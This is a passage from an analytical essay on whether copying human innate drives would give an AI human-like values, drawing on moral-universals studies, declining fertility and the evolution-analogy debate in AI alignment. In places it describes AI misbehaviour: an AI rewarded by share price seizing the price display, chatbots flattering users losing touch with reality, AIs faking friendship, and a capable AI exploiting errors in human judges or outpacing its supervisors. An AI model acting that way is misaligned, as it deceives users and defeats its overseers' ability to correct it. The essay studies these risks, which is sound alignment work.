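Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for values that all societies share. They theorised that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

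Curry and colleagues tested this on a large archive of books and articles by anthropologists. The archive includes a random sample of 60 societies, drawn from six regions of the world to limit the number that had copied one another. It has at least 1,200 pages on each society, some of them by a trained observer who stayed for more than a year and knew the language. They pulled out 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad.

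They found 962 such judgements, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired a person bold enough to steal openly. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property. The favourable judgements were about equally common in all six regions.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a society can come to value anything. If the link between drives and values were very loose, some of the 60 societies should have despised courage or thought it wrong to help one's family, and none did. But the result is less clear-cut than 961 out of 962 makes it look. The average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, so more than a third of the possible cases had no evidence to count. The coding rules also favoured approval, since the words "family loyalty" or "property rights" alone counted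 as a favourable judgement. And two of the three authors read all the paragraphs and chose 1,426 as relevant before a coder who didn't know the hypothesis judged that selection.

That coder's overall agreement with the authors was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For fairness it was only 0.14, because the coder had counted every kind of sharing. They resolved their differences by discussion. All the disagreements were about whether a paragraph expressed a judgement, and none were about whether the judgement was favourable, so better coding would probably change the totals more than the conclusion.

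*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to analyze the texts. It again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. This shows that the first result did not depend on a small sample or on three people's reading of the texts. The larger study can't correct for what anthropologists chose to write down, because its texts come from the same archive as before.

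A developer also wouldn't want to copy the whole list of shared values. The coders counted avenging a relative's death under "family", and taking the group's side in a dispute or going to war for it under "group". The list includes deference to superiors but has no separate category for kindness to strangers. Curry and colleagues found ample praise for generosity, but they often couldn't tell whether it was for generosity to relatives, to friends or to people in general. This leaves open how far concern extends beyond one's own circle, which is the question that matters most for an AI.

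Societies also differ in how strongly they hold these values. Curry and colleagues cite older surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and 90 of 168 considered it legitimate for a group of relatives to take vengeance. A count of favourable mentions misses these differences, because nearly everyone may agree that loyalty and peace are both good and still disagree about whether to avenge a murdered cousin.

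Innate drives may not be the only reason for the agreement. In the theory that Curry and colleagues tested, morality is partly biological and partly invented by people. All 60 societies had to raise children, share food and stop fights, and some of them may have arrived at the same rules because those rules work. To the extent that they did, the agreement comes from the problems people face, and an AI with human drives but different problems might not arrive at the same rules.

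### People who care more and people who care less

Within a single society, some people are overwhelmed by a friend's distress and others are hardly bothered. Byrnes sees such differences as a sign that a drive is innate, because nearly everyone picks up a useful habit that anyone can learn, such as scratching an itch with their fingernails. If wanting admiration were just a habit of this kind, nearly everyone would want it, yet some psychopaths seem to lack the desire almost entirely.

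Small differences in the drives could also have large effects on values. Byrnes describes an imaginary woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly when someone looks at her or speaks to her. She has the same circuit as everyone else, but it fires mostly when other people are thinking about her, so she grows up caring a lot about being liked and less about how others are doing. If this is right, a developer who copied the circuit correctly but set one threshold slightly wrong could get an AI that mainly wants admiration.

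Some people with roughly standard human drives grow up cruel or indifferent. On the face of it, this counts against copying those drives, because a process that sometimes produces such people is too unreliable to use for a powerful machine.

Quintin Pope, who worked on these questions with Turner, draws the opposite conclusion. Suppose we pick the most caring person out of a thousand. Choosing one from two takes one bit of information, and each doubling of the group adds another bit, so choosing one from a thousand takes about ten. That is far less information than it takes to specify a short computer program, but it is enough to get from an average person to an exceptionally kind one. Pope infers that whatever makes people care about each other can be pushed further, because people would hardly differ if it were already at its limit.

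The argument has merit, but bits measure how rare a person is, not how much more caring. The tallest man in a thousand is also ten bits from average, and he is only about an eighth taller. If caring followed a bell curve, the most caring person in a thousand would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the most caring in a million, at twenty bits, about 4.9. Doubling the bits would therefore increase the distance from the mean by only about half. Pope plans to find out what makes some people more caring and adjust it directly, rather than just select people. But then we need to know that the cause is something we can adjust. Byrnes, citing research on heredity, thinks that differences between people from the same culture come mostly from the strength of their drives. To the extent that the differences come from luck or upbringing, strengthening the drives won't reproduce them.

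Someone also has to judge who the most caring person is. Approval Reward makes people want to look compassionate, so the person judged most caring might be the one who most wants to look that way. More sympathy may not always be better, either. Byrnes notes that sympathy on its own would favour putting unhappy people into a machine that gave them pleasant experiences, whether or not they agreed. The kindest people presumably have a good balance of several drives, and we would have to use Pope's ten bits to get that balance right as well as to increase caring.

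### Only one kind of learner

Everyone in these comparisons had a human brain and body and grew up in a human society. The 60 societies differ in culture, but only within limits, since adults in all of them feed their children and talk to them. Individuals differ somewhat in their drives, but hardly at all in their bodies or how they learn. So the evidence shows that human drives produce broadly similar values when everything else is human too. It can't show how much of the similarity is due to the drives, which are the only part the developer would copy.

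Byrnes's circuit, if it exists, depends on some of those other things. Mia can read Leo's unhappiness because she has been unhappy herself, and because his unhappiness is much like hers. Even between people, this kind of inference sometimes fails, as when someone plans a friend's birthday around what they themselves would enjoy. A learner that had never been hungry, hurt or lonely would have no such feelings of its own from which to infer someone else's.

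## How far people depart from genetic fitness

People can love their children as much as their ancestors did and still have far fewer of them. Whether that is a failure in terms of genetic fitness depends on what we measure, and people who argue about it have often measured different things.

Take a couple with two children in a country where the average is 1.5. There are at least four ways to judge how they are doing:

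- By conscious aims, they are not pursuing fitness at all. They wanted a family, and neither of them has ever thought about spreading genes.
- By individual reproductive behaviour, which compares the descendants people leave with the number they could have left, they fall short. They could have afforded a third child and bought a bigger house instead.
- By population size, they belong to a very successful species. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* puts it at about 8.3 billion people in 2026.
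- By relative gene frequency, meaning the share of a population's genes that are copies of theirs, they are doing well. Two children against an average of 1.5 raises their share by a third, even though the country is shrinking.

### What people are trying to do

Hardly anyone seems to aim at genetic fitness, but a few writers have argued that some people do. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, mentions the old nobility's talk of bloodlines and the command to be fruitful and multiply. An online essay now titled *Deprecated* made a stronger claim, that some people choose their partners and careers to have as many healthy offspring as possible. During a first pregnancy, its author began to feel like part of an organism that spans generations.

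The author withdrew the claim after readers described what a real fitness maximizer would be like. One, writing as TekhneMakre, replied that such a person would have cared about their cousins in the same way long before the pregnancy. A cousin's relatedness is an eighth and a child's is a half, so a cousin's survival would have mattered a quarter as much as a child's. The feeling that began with the pregnancy looks more like a parent's ordinary love for their own child.

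Identical twins are another example. Twins who want children usually still want their own after the other twin has a baby, even though they are as closely related to that baby as they would be to their own. A twin who wanted only fitness would not mind which of them had the baby.

As another test, Nate Soares asked parents whether they would object if their children's minds moved into silicon and no longer had genomes. Even *Deprecated* would not have objected. Judged by their conscious aims, then, people depart almost completely from genetic fitness. But selection worked through drives for food, company and sex, and people's conscious aims are little evidence of how well those drives work.

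### How many children people have

Women had about 5.3 children on average in 1963, 3.31 in 1990, and 2.25 according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. According to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries* (2026), fertility is below that level in 131 of the 237 countries and areas the UN tracks, and about 68% of the world's people live in those 131.

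Global fertility may have fallen below the replacement level this year. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it has, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). They put the global replacement level nearer 2.20 children per woman, because more people die young in poor countries. The UN's central projection puts the drop below replacement two decades away.

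A low birth rate doesn't by itself show that people leave fewer descendants than they could. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" that bred as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world. Parents with four children who each have one child have four grandchildren, while parents with two children who each have three have six. Many evolutionary demographers have therefore argued that small modern families might be good for fitness, provided that the money and attention parents give each child lead to enough additional descendants.

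Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, used data on Swedish families to test whether having fewer children leads to more descendants in the long run. People who had few children had richer and higher-status descendants for up to four generations, but fewer of them. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where Goodman worked, described small families as a strategic choice that helps children and grandchildren get ahead. The wealth might still help more descendants survive a future famine or war, which twentieth-century Sweden largely escaped. Without such a disaster, having few children raised the family's status but reduced the parents' genetic fitness.

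Comparing rich and poor people in the same society leads to a similar conclusion. If people turned their resources into descendants, those with the most resources should have the most children. Liu and Lummaa (2013) trace biologists' interest in falling birth rates to a 1986 paper in which Daniel Vining observed that high-status families in modern societies did not have the most children.

Sperm donation is an even clearer case. A few donors have had hundreds of children. For a man who would otherwise have two, 200 would be a hundred times as many, for very little effort or money. The essayist Gwern Branwen observes that almost no men act on this, though nearly all could work it out. A man who cared only about descendants would apply to clinic after clinic, under false names if necessary. The doctors who secretly used their own sperm on their patients probably came closest to this, but Branwen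 notes under *Deprecated* that none of them seems to have spent money on having more children, though they could have paid for a dozen surrogate mothers.

A man could achieve the hundredfold gain only because other men aren't trying to. Men can't all have 200 children, because women would have to bear them. So the figure shows how little men compete to donate sperm, which is good evidence about what they want, but it doesn't measure how far the average man falls short of what all men could achieve.

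Falling birth rates have a similar limitation as evidence. If everybody has two children instead of six, no gene becomes rarer relative to any other, because selection depends on differences in how many children people have.

### Favouring relatives

Fitness also includes what people do for their relatives, and here their behaviour follows it more closely. Hamilton's rule concerns real sacrifices by the helper, but earlier experiments had used imaginary or trivial ones. In *Kinship and altruism* (2007), Madsen, Tunney and colleagues asked people from two cultures to hold a posture that became more painful over time. How long they held it determined how much a particular relative received.

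People held the posture longer for closer relatives. By Hamilton's rule, someone should accept a fitness loss of up to *rB*, so for the same benefit they should put up with twice as much for a brother (*r* = 1/2) as for a nephew (1/4), and four times as much as for a cousin (1/8). The times did not fit these proportions exactly. Madsen and colleagues suggest that cultures may differ in how they weigh kinship, or that the task was too crude to detect fine distinctions. If the pain builds up, holding the posture for twice as long also causes more than twice as much pain, so we shouldn't expect the times to be proportional to relatedness.

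Affection might be one of the things that guide people. Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, studied how far people travel to see family members. They travelled further for closer kin. Among distant relatives, relatedness made no difference once Pollet and colleagues allowed for emotional closeness. But people travelled further to see parents, children and siblings than emotional closeness could explain. A sense of duty or a more specific drive might account for that.

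The results for distant relatives are what we would expect if affection is still a fairly good proxy for relatedness, despite exceptions such as adoption.

### Eight billion people

Cannell argues that none of these shortfalls matters, because the size of the human population shows that evolution succeeded. By that measure, if a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. People fear that an AI much more capable than its makers will pursue its own ends and produce a result that is worthless by their standards. The equivalent for evolution would be human extinction, but the species multiplied as human brains became vastly more capable. Cannell therefore regards the use of condoms as a minor flaw in a design that works.

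Cannell also argues that if intelligent species tended to stop breeding, we should find traces of them, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs. We have found no such traces, but we would also find none if humans are the first species on Earth to have got this far. In that case we have only one example, and we don't yet know its outcome.

TekhneMakre replied that Cannell had the wrong measure. Natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the population grows. TekhneMakre imagined two genes to show the difference. Gene A helps its carriers compared with everyone else but makes the whole species reproduce a little less. Gene B does the reverse. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 carries the gene and that, to keep things simple, every animal's offspring are exact copies of it. With some invented birth rates, this is what happens in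 one generation:

| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring per carrier | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Offspring per non-carrier | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Carriers in the next generation | 500 | 550 |
| Total population | 950 | 1,150 |
| Carriers' share | 52.6% | 47.8% |

Gene B is on course to disappear, although it has more copies now than before. Gene A is replacing its alternatives in a shrinking species, and will continue to do so even if this causes the species to die out.

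Cannell answered that a gene like A dies out with its species, and that selection between groups and species works against such genes. TekhneMakre agreed that this happens but thought nearly all selection happens within a species. No search could ever fail if we waited for an extreme result and then said it was the goal all along.

TekhneMakre is right about how selection works. Hamilton's rule also compares helpers with non-helpers, regardless of whether the species prospers. But relative frequency only measures which people and which genes are gaining on the others. It can't measure the success of humanity as a whole, because the shares of all human genes add up to 100% whatever people do. Cannell's measure is more natural for someone worried about extinction.

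Its weakness is that it provides little evidence about minds. One commenter on Cannell's essay suggested comparing species by total body weight, by which only cattle do better than humans. Cattle do well because farmers like beef and milk, so their numbers are no evidence that a cow's desires serve her genes particularly well. Human numbers are also weak evidence about human desires. People wanted food and healthy children, and the ways they found to get them also kept billions more people alive.

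The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues more broadly that genes have controlled brains fairly well. Brains react much faster than genes can change, and they can learn about the world, which genes cannot. A superintelligent AI would have a similar advantage over us. Animals that found it rewarding to swim towards large predators were soon eaten, so they stopped passing on their genes. After some 540 million years of this selection, surviving animals mostly want things that help them survive and breed.

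Miller's own conclusion is less optimistic than Cannell's. Evolution went through quadrillions of animals to get this far, and most of them failed. Miller adds that almost all vertebrate species die out within a million years. Looking only at the survivors makes the method seem much more reliable than it was. The method also depended on selection continually removing the failures over many generations.

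The human population may not keep growing, either. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* gives the UN projection of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion by the end of the century. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, then a decline that starts slowly and speeds up.

Such a fall would take centuries to overturn Cannell's verdict, so a species could ignore fitness for that long and still look like a success by this measure. If women everywhere had 1.6 children, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the one before. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, there would still be about 550 million people, hundreds of times the population of a typical great ape species on Cannell's figures.

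### What contraception changed

The usual explanation for small families is that the desire for sex used to be enough to produce children, until contraception let people have sex without having children, leaving their desires unchanged. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this idea as "adaptive lag".

The dates don't fit this very well. In most of Europe, birth rates began to fall in the second half of the nineteenth century, long before the pill, while living standards were rising. Couples had older, less reliable methods, and Cannell says something like the condom is at least 5,000 years old. Modern contraception made small families much easier to have, but many people must have wanted them already.

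Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, objects that a desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants. A newborn dies if nobody looks after it, so people also had to want children and want to care for them. And they have always weighed those desires against others. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, and they tend to have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work. Some forager parents have limited their families by infanticide. Anthropologists recorded it after 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia.

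Sotala concludes that people still have the desires selection gave them and still weigh those desires much as before. Raising children again takes a lot of resources, as it did for foragers, so people have fewer. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of people had no children and didn't want any.

Branwen answered that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already been through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. This is presumably why birth rates respond so strongly when contraception becomes available. Another AI researcher, Leo Gao, accepted that the desires are old but thought that even foragers probably had enough children to replace themselves. That seems a fair reply, because even if people still weigh children against other things as their ancestors did, in most countries they no longer have enough children to sustain the population. Sotala agrees that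 an old desire can have new results, and mainly denies that people's behaviour has become unrecognizable.

Turner had a related argument with Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher. Armstrong said that people once seemed to value having children and enjoying sex as a bundle, and that contraception had left them valuing only the enjoyment of sex. Armstrong compared this to wireheading, in which an agent gets its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, an AI that runs a company and is rewarded when the share price rises might take control of the display that shows the price. Turner denied that contraception had led to anything like wireheading, arguing that different rewards had taught people to want sex and to want children, and that contraception let them have one without the other.

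Turner's account explains more of what people do. Couples with reliable contraception stop using it when they want a baby, and some go through years of fertility treatment, which would be odd if sex were the only part of the bundle they still valued. But Armstrong's second point is harder to answer. Before contraception, nobody had to decide whether they valued sex for itself or as part of having a family, and if asked, people would have given mixed answers. People today say their ancestors' real values have survived, but they decided which values were real after seeing which survived.

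Neither of them had data on whether people's wants had changed, but some exist for Brazil. Women there had 5.8 children on average in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991. The government never adopted a policy to limit births, and for a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%, and a huge audience watched the network Globo's evening soap operas. In 115 of these soap operas, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

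Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, and La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea used this in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012) to estimate its effect on births. Women in areas with the signal had significantly fewer children. In a 2008 version of the study, they estimated that the signal lowered a woman's average chance of giving birth in a given year by 6%, about as much as two more years of education. The reduction was 8% for women aged 25 to 34 and 11% for those aged 35 to 44, with no clear effect on younger women. So women seem to have had their first children at the usual age and stopped having children sooner.

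Births in an area did not start to fall until Globo's signal arrived, and a signal in neighbouring areas made no difference. This suggests that Globo did not just expand into places where families were already shrinking. Governments also tended to hand out broadcasting licences as political favours, which makes it less likely that birth rates determined where the network expanded.

La Ferrara and colleagues found that a rival network, which showed programmes from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on fertility. If Globo had lowered fertility just by giving couples something else to do in the evening, the rival network should have lowered it too. Globo's effect was strongest among women close in age to the main characters. Parents who could receive Globo were also more likely to name their children after characters in that year's soap operas.

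This is good evidence that the programmes influenced people, but it doesn't prove that they changed how many children women wanted. The census didn't record that, and viewers may have learned that a small family was possible rather than desirable. Still, copying the heroine's name and family size looks like imitation of someone admired, which Byrnes's Approval Reward would lead us to expect. The drive could have stayed the same while viewers began wanting to resemble different people.

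The effect was also small compared with the whole decline. A 6% drop from Brazil's 1980 figure of 4.4 children per woman would give about 4.1, but the figure had fallen to 2.9 by 1991. More schooling explains a large part of the rest. Contraception, mainly sterilization and the pill, let women act on a wish for fewer children, and television was one of several things that seem to have strengthened that wish.

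People depart from genetic fitness partly because their old desires now have different results and partly because they have learned to want different things. The second cause is part of how drives lead to values, and it would matter for any AI that keeps learning.

### Selection since contraception

Selection still acts on people who use contraception. Women from large families tend to have somewhat larger families themselves, and if part of the reason is genetic, genes that make people want more children should now be spreading. A strong wish for children may now make a great deal of difference to how many a person has, though it made less when nearly everyone who had sex had children.

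Under favourable assumptions, this could happen quickly. Suppose that 5% of people have a disposition to raise three children per couple, that everyone else raises 1.5, and that people with the disposition marry each other and always pass it on. After four generations, the population would have fallen to 55% of its original size. After five, people with the disposition would be in the majority and the population would be growing again.

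Real inheritance is much weaker than this, and children often grow up to want smaller families than their parents had. Brazil's birth rate halved in about twenty years, less than one generation, so culture can easily change birth rates faster than any genetic change of this kind. The review *Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that fertility treatment may help keep genes for poor fertility in the population. Selection may therefore be increasing people's desire for children while their physical ability to conceive declines.

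Even if selection caught up, it would probably make people fonder of babies rather than make them want genetic fitness. Such people would have more children, but some would presumably also adopt.

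## The case that evolution's failure counts against the method

Selection may make people fonder of babies, but that won't make them care about gene frequencies. Critics of the copying proposal expect a developer to have the same problem, because the developer would choose drives to get a certain result, but the AI would come to want whatever those drives reward.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

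1. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness in human ancestors.
2. The drives it arrived at produce minds that do not pursue fitness.
3. A developer who builds an AI by choosing its drives is in the position that natural selection was in.
4. The developer should therefore not expect the AI to have the intended values.

Hardly anyone denies that people fail to pursue fitness, and only a few writers deny that selection favoured it. The third premise is the contested one, because developers, unlike selection, know what they want, can look at what they are building and can change it.

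Yudkowsky thinks developers are in much the same position anyway, because training corrects beliefs better than it corrects goals. An animal that is wrong about where the lions are soon discovers its mistake. In the list that MIRI published, Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, but not at a goal that leads to the right behaviour in every case tested and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. A hominid that wanted food and sex would have acted much like one that wanted descendants, so selection did little to favour the second. Yudkowsky concludes that abilities carry over to new conditions better than goals do. For example, human intelligence still worked on the Moon, while human drives produced fewer descendants once contraception was widely available.

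Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that today's developers can't avoid this by understanding the machine, because they don't understand it. They let a training process adjust the AI until it behaves as they want, without knowing what inside it produces the behaviour. Natural selection gave squirrels an urge to bury nuts because that urge could evolve more easily than the ability to plan for winter. Similarly, developers rewarded chatbots for answers that users liked. This did not distinguish helping people from pleasing them, and some chatbots flattered users who were losing touch with reality.

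The flattery example doesn't fully apply to a developer who copies human drives, because the developer would know which drives the machine had, though not what it would learn to want as a result.

### What the argument is meant to prove

Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), asked readers to keep three claims apart:

- Humans do not maximize genetic fitness, and often give some of it up for other things.
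- If an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness, the future would not be very good.
- AIs will not be nice by default, so they won't leave humanity a decent share of the universe out of a spirit of cooperation.

Soares thinks it is obvious that humans don't maximize genetic fitness. Suppose a surgeon offered to replace your enjoyment of scenery and paintings with a device that did more to help you survive and find a partner. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares would refuse, and so would most people.

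The claim that the future would have little good in it needs more argument. People love their children, which is fairly close to caring about fitness, so an AI that got equally close to human values might seem good enough. Soares replies that things that normally go together tend to separate at extremes, and a powerful AI could reach those extremes. If we then objected, the AI would care about as much as people would if evolution could object to condoms. Soares leaves the argument about niceness for later, but calls it wishful thinking to expect that living among other intelligent beings would make an AI fair and honest.

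People's failure to maximize genetic fitness is, by itself, a fact about people. It counts against copying human drives only if it also supports the claim about the future.

After a long exchange with Gao, Sotala distinguished a weak conclusion from a strong one. The weak conclusion is that a mind shaped to do something in one setting may do something else in another, and nobody can say in advance how different its behaviour will be. The strong conclusion is that we should expect its behaviour to have almost nothing to do with the original purpose. Sotala accepts the weak conclusion and rejects the strong one. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post otherwise hostile to the argument, does the same.

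*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2025), paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained "tells you little about what it will want" in other conditions. This claim alone doesn't show that an AI's values would be bad. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky relies on the unlimited number of possible goals. If nearly all of them would lead to a future that people would find worthless, then an AI whose goals we can't predict will probably have one of those.

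The human case establishes the weak conclusion, since one example is enough to show that something can happen. To learn how often it happens, we need either more examples or a reason to think that selection's difficulties were typical.

### Did selection have a target?

Sotala also objects to the premise that selection favoured fitness. On this view, selection favours traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours each one.

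Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. The breeder chooses by appearance, and lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies, the original 120 light variants become 5,400 and the 80 dark ones become 2,600, which gives the light variant a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5. But it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, because the breeder wanted light moths and the fitness figures only measure how strong that preference was.

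In the wild, the colour that selection favours in moths can change. Dark moths were rare in England until factory soot blackened some cities and made the moths harder for birds to see. They became common there, but light moths took over again when the air cleared. Sotala argues that if selection favours first one trait and then its opposite, it has no constant target that a mind could fail to meet. Selection also favoured people who cared for their children and felt jealous of rivals, and people still do both.

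Gao replied that the colours in the wild are not arbitrary. The breeder's taste determines which moths have high fitness, whereas in a sooty city dark moths spread because they survive and reproduce better. Likewise, a program learning to play Go may take up a tactic that beats weak opponents and drop it when they learn to defend, but it is learning to win the whole time. Sotala answered that selection sometimes reverses completely, as with bacteria that evolve a poison, lose it and evolve it again. In each phase, though, the bacteria that spread are the ones that multiply faster, so Gao's description still fits.

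A related objection is that evolution has no goals. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but the process that trains an AI has no goals either. The argument requires only a standard by which some variants become more common than others.

Sotala's point about traits is harder to dismiss. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, illustrates it with a dairy farm. We say the farmer breeds cows for milk, although one could insist that the cows are "really" evolving for fitness. If we describe human evolution the same way, our ancestors evolved to mate, hunt, make allies and avoid disease, and selection produced roughly the traits it favored. The optimist adds that aliens watching early humans could have guessed that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun.

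So the outcome looks like a success if we judge it by the particular traits, but not if we judge it by genetic fitness, the abstract standard behind them. An AI developer usually has an abstract standard in mind, such as kindness, but can only reward particular things, such as a calmer voice after a hug. By Sotala's argument, the developer should expect an AI that likes calmer voices. This is encouraging only if wanting calmer voices is close enough to kindness, which the critics doubt.

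### Choosing drives is not the same as choosing values

Pope makes a different objection in a comment on So8res's post. Selection can influence a person's values only through innate drives and the way the brain learns. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by altering only the shape of the fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

Developers have more direct control over an AI's values than evolution had over ours. They train most AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts every number in a network slightly, in whichever direction would have improved its result. Those numbers include whatever makes up the AI's values. The AI will also probably have a concept of human values before training ends, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness.

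James Payor, replying to Pope, denied that this is much of an improvement, because the network has no separate part labelled "values" for gradient descent to work on. Like selection, gradient descent makes whatever small change improves the score, regardless of how the improvement comes about. Payor is right that someone could be able to change every number without knowing which change would make an AI kind. But the difference Pope identified still holds, since gradient descent can correct a particular mind while that mind is learning, whereas selection can only change the starting point of its descendants.

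*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, arguing that selection produces a genome, from which many different brains can grow, while a training run produces one particular AI. No genome could guarantee that every adult who grows from it will want a particular, highly abstract thing. Selection's failure to find such a genome therefore shows, at most, that we would fail to give an AI the right values by choosing only its architecture and training settings. The post adds that nobody is trying to do that.

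But the copying proposal comes close to doing that. Byrnes's plan has the developer shape the AI's values in the same indirect way as the genome shapes a child's. So Pope's reply is a better defence of ordinary chatbots, whose developers train their behaviour directly, than of an AI with human-like drives.

Yudkowsky once rejected the proposal on the opposite grounds. The blogger Scott Alexander had asked why people couldn't observe how evolution implemented human morality and build AIs on the same design. Yudkowsky answered that gradient descent on a huge network would never produce anything like an evolved human, who starts with 7.5 megabytes of information about brain wiring and then has a childhood. A reader pointed out that Alexander had not suggested gradient descent would find the 7.5 megabytes. People would have to work out that information by studying brains and then write it in.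 This answers Yudkowsky's objection, but it also puts the developer in the genome's position. The developer would specify the drives without knowing what a learner would make of them.

The copied drives would at least have led to human values before, whereas selection had no such precedent for anything it tried. Apart from that, the developer differs from selection most in what the developer can do during the childhood.

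### Supervising a learner

Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) estimates how little selection could do while a person is learning. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Some writers expect one because human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion brain updates for each step of selection. If a child is learning to care about something that will leave them with no descendants, selection does not correct this during the child's life.

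According to Pope, a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's result would have to build a learner whose reward isn't defined in terms of the intended values, let it do billions of times more learning than the process that designed it did, and leave it entirely unsupervised. Pope thinks no sane developer would do this.

Human drives don't mention human values, and a developer copying them might well choose the reward formula only once, or a few times, before a very long period of learning. Avoiding evolution's failure would therefore depend on supervision. A developer who sees the AI learning to enjoy admiration more than friendship can stop the training, change the reward and start again.

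The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this would be enough. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he points out that fitness does supervise human culture in a way. Celibate religious movements, for example, have always had trouble growing because their members don't have children. This pressure kept culture closer to fitness when culture changed slowly, but it works less well now that culture changes a great deal within one lifetime. A learner can get ahead of its supervisor without being a billion times faster, as long as it is fast enough or good enough at what matters.

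The speeds could easily differ by that much. If an AI makes 100 decisions a second and a person needs a minute to judge one, the person can check one in 6,000. Other AIs could check the rest, but then somebody has to make sure those AIs have the right values.

Pope also argues that contraception isn't an example of a finished mind going wrong in new conditions. Each person alive today learned from scratch in the modern world, so each is a fresh training run with different data. Mowshowitz accepts this description but isn't reassured, because developers will also keep training new AIs with new data and methods. If values depend that heavily on the details of training, then good results from one AI are weaker evidence about the next. Pope's argument therefore seems only to move the problem from how a mind behaves after training to whether training can be repeated with similar results, which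 a developer who copies drives needs.

### Breeders, and what selection had that they lack

Developers who supervise and correct an AI may be more like animal breeders than like natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes this case with dogs. Breeders chose which behaviour to reward and the conditions the dogs lived in, and dogs of many modern breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprompted. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined breeding humans for friendliness in the same way. Christiano thought that if the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, it might not break down until the humans being bred were far more capable than anyone is now.

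Breeding also goes wrong, as the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out. When breeders picked the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, hoping for fewer births, they got insects that ate one another's larvae. A breeder who had thought of bullying could have scored the whole coop instead of each hen. The optimist in the dialogue takes this as a reason to think carefully before choosing what to reward. I agree, but someone still has to foresee the bullying, or at least notice it while the animals are too weak to do much harm. The essay on dogs raises a similar concern about its own example, that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who were better at loving and playing with them.

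Selection also had advantages that a developer lacks. It acted on vast numbers of animals, and failures didn't set it back. Yudkowsky stresses in the MIRI list that developers won't get a thousand failed attempts at having a very powerful AI do something drastic in the real world. They have to train it on safer tasks and hope that its good behaviour carries over.

Selection also scored animals on their actual descendants, a score that no animal could fake. A developer can't measure kindness this way and has to rely on people's judgements, which contain predictable errors that a capable AI could learn to exploit. So critics can argue that selection had an exact score and an enormous number of trials, and still did not produce minds that wanted what it scored. But selection needed so many trials because no understanding guided it, and a developer who knows why a drive works should need fewer.

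Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI training differs from evolution, but think the differences make kindness less likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that selection had to fit its instructions for a whole body into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Looking like a good friend was useful to our ancestors, but the genome had no room for complete instructions for faking it, and genes that made people real friends were a shorter way to get the same effect. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate patterns of conversation, so it can produce an AI that seems like a good friend but isn't one.

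This is a good argument against expecting a chatbot to become a friend by imitating one. It is less of a problem for the copying proposal, which would deliberately write in the short version. But Yudkowsky and Soares have a point against both approaches when they say that biologists have probably not yet identified everything that made humans friendly. A developer working from today's theories could leave out something essential.

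### How much one case can tell us

Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence at all about AI. In his example, if a car company's vehicles sometimes explode because "insane space clowns" run the company and use landmines as hubcaps, other car makers have nothing to learn from the explosions. By the same reasoning, once we know what caused evolution's result and that this cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing that result as evidence about AI.

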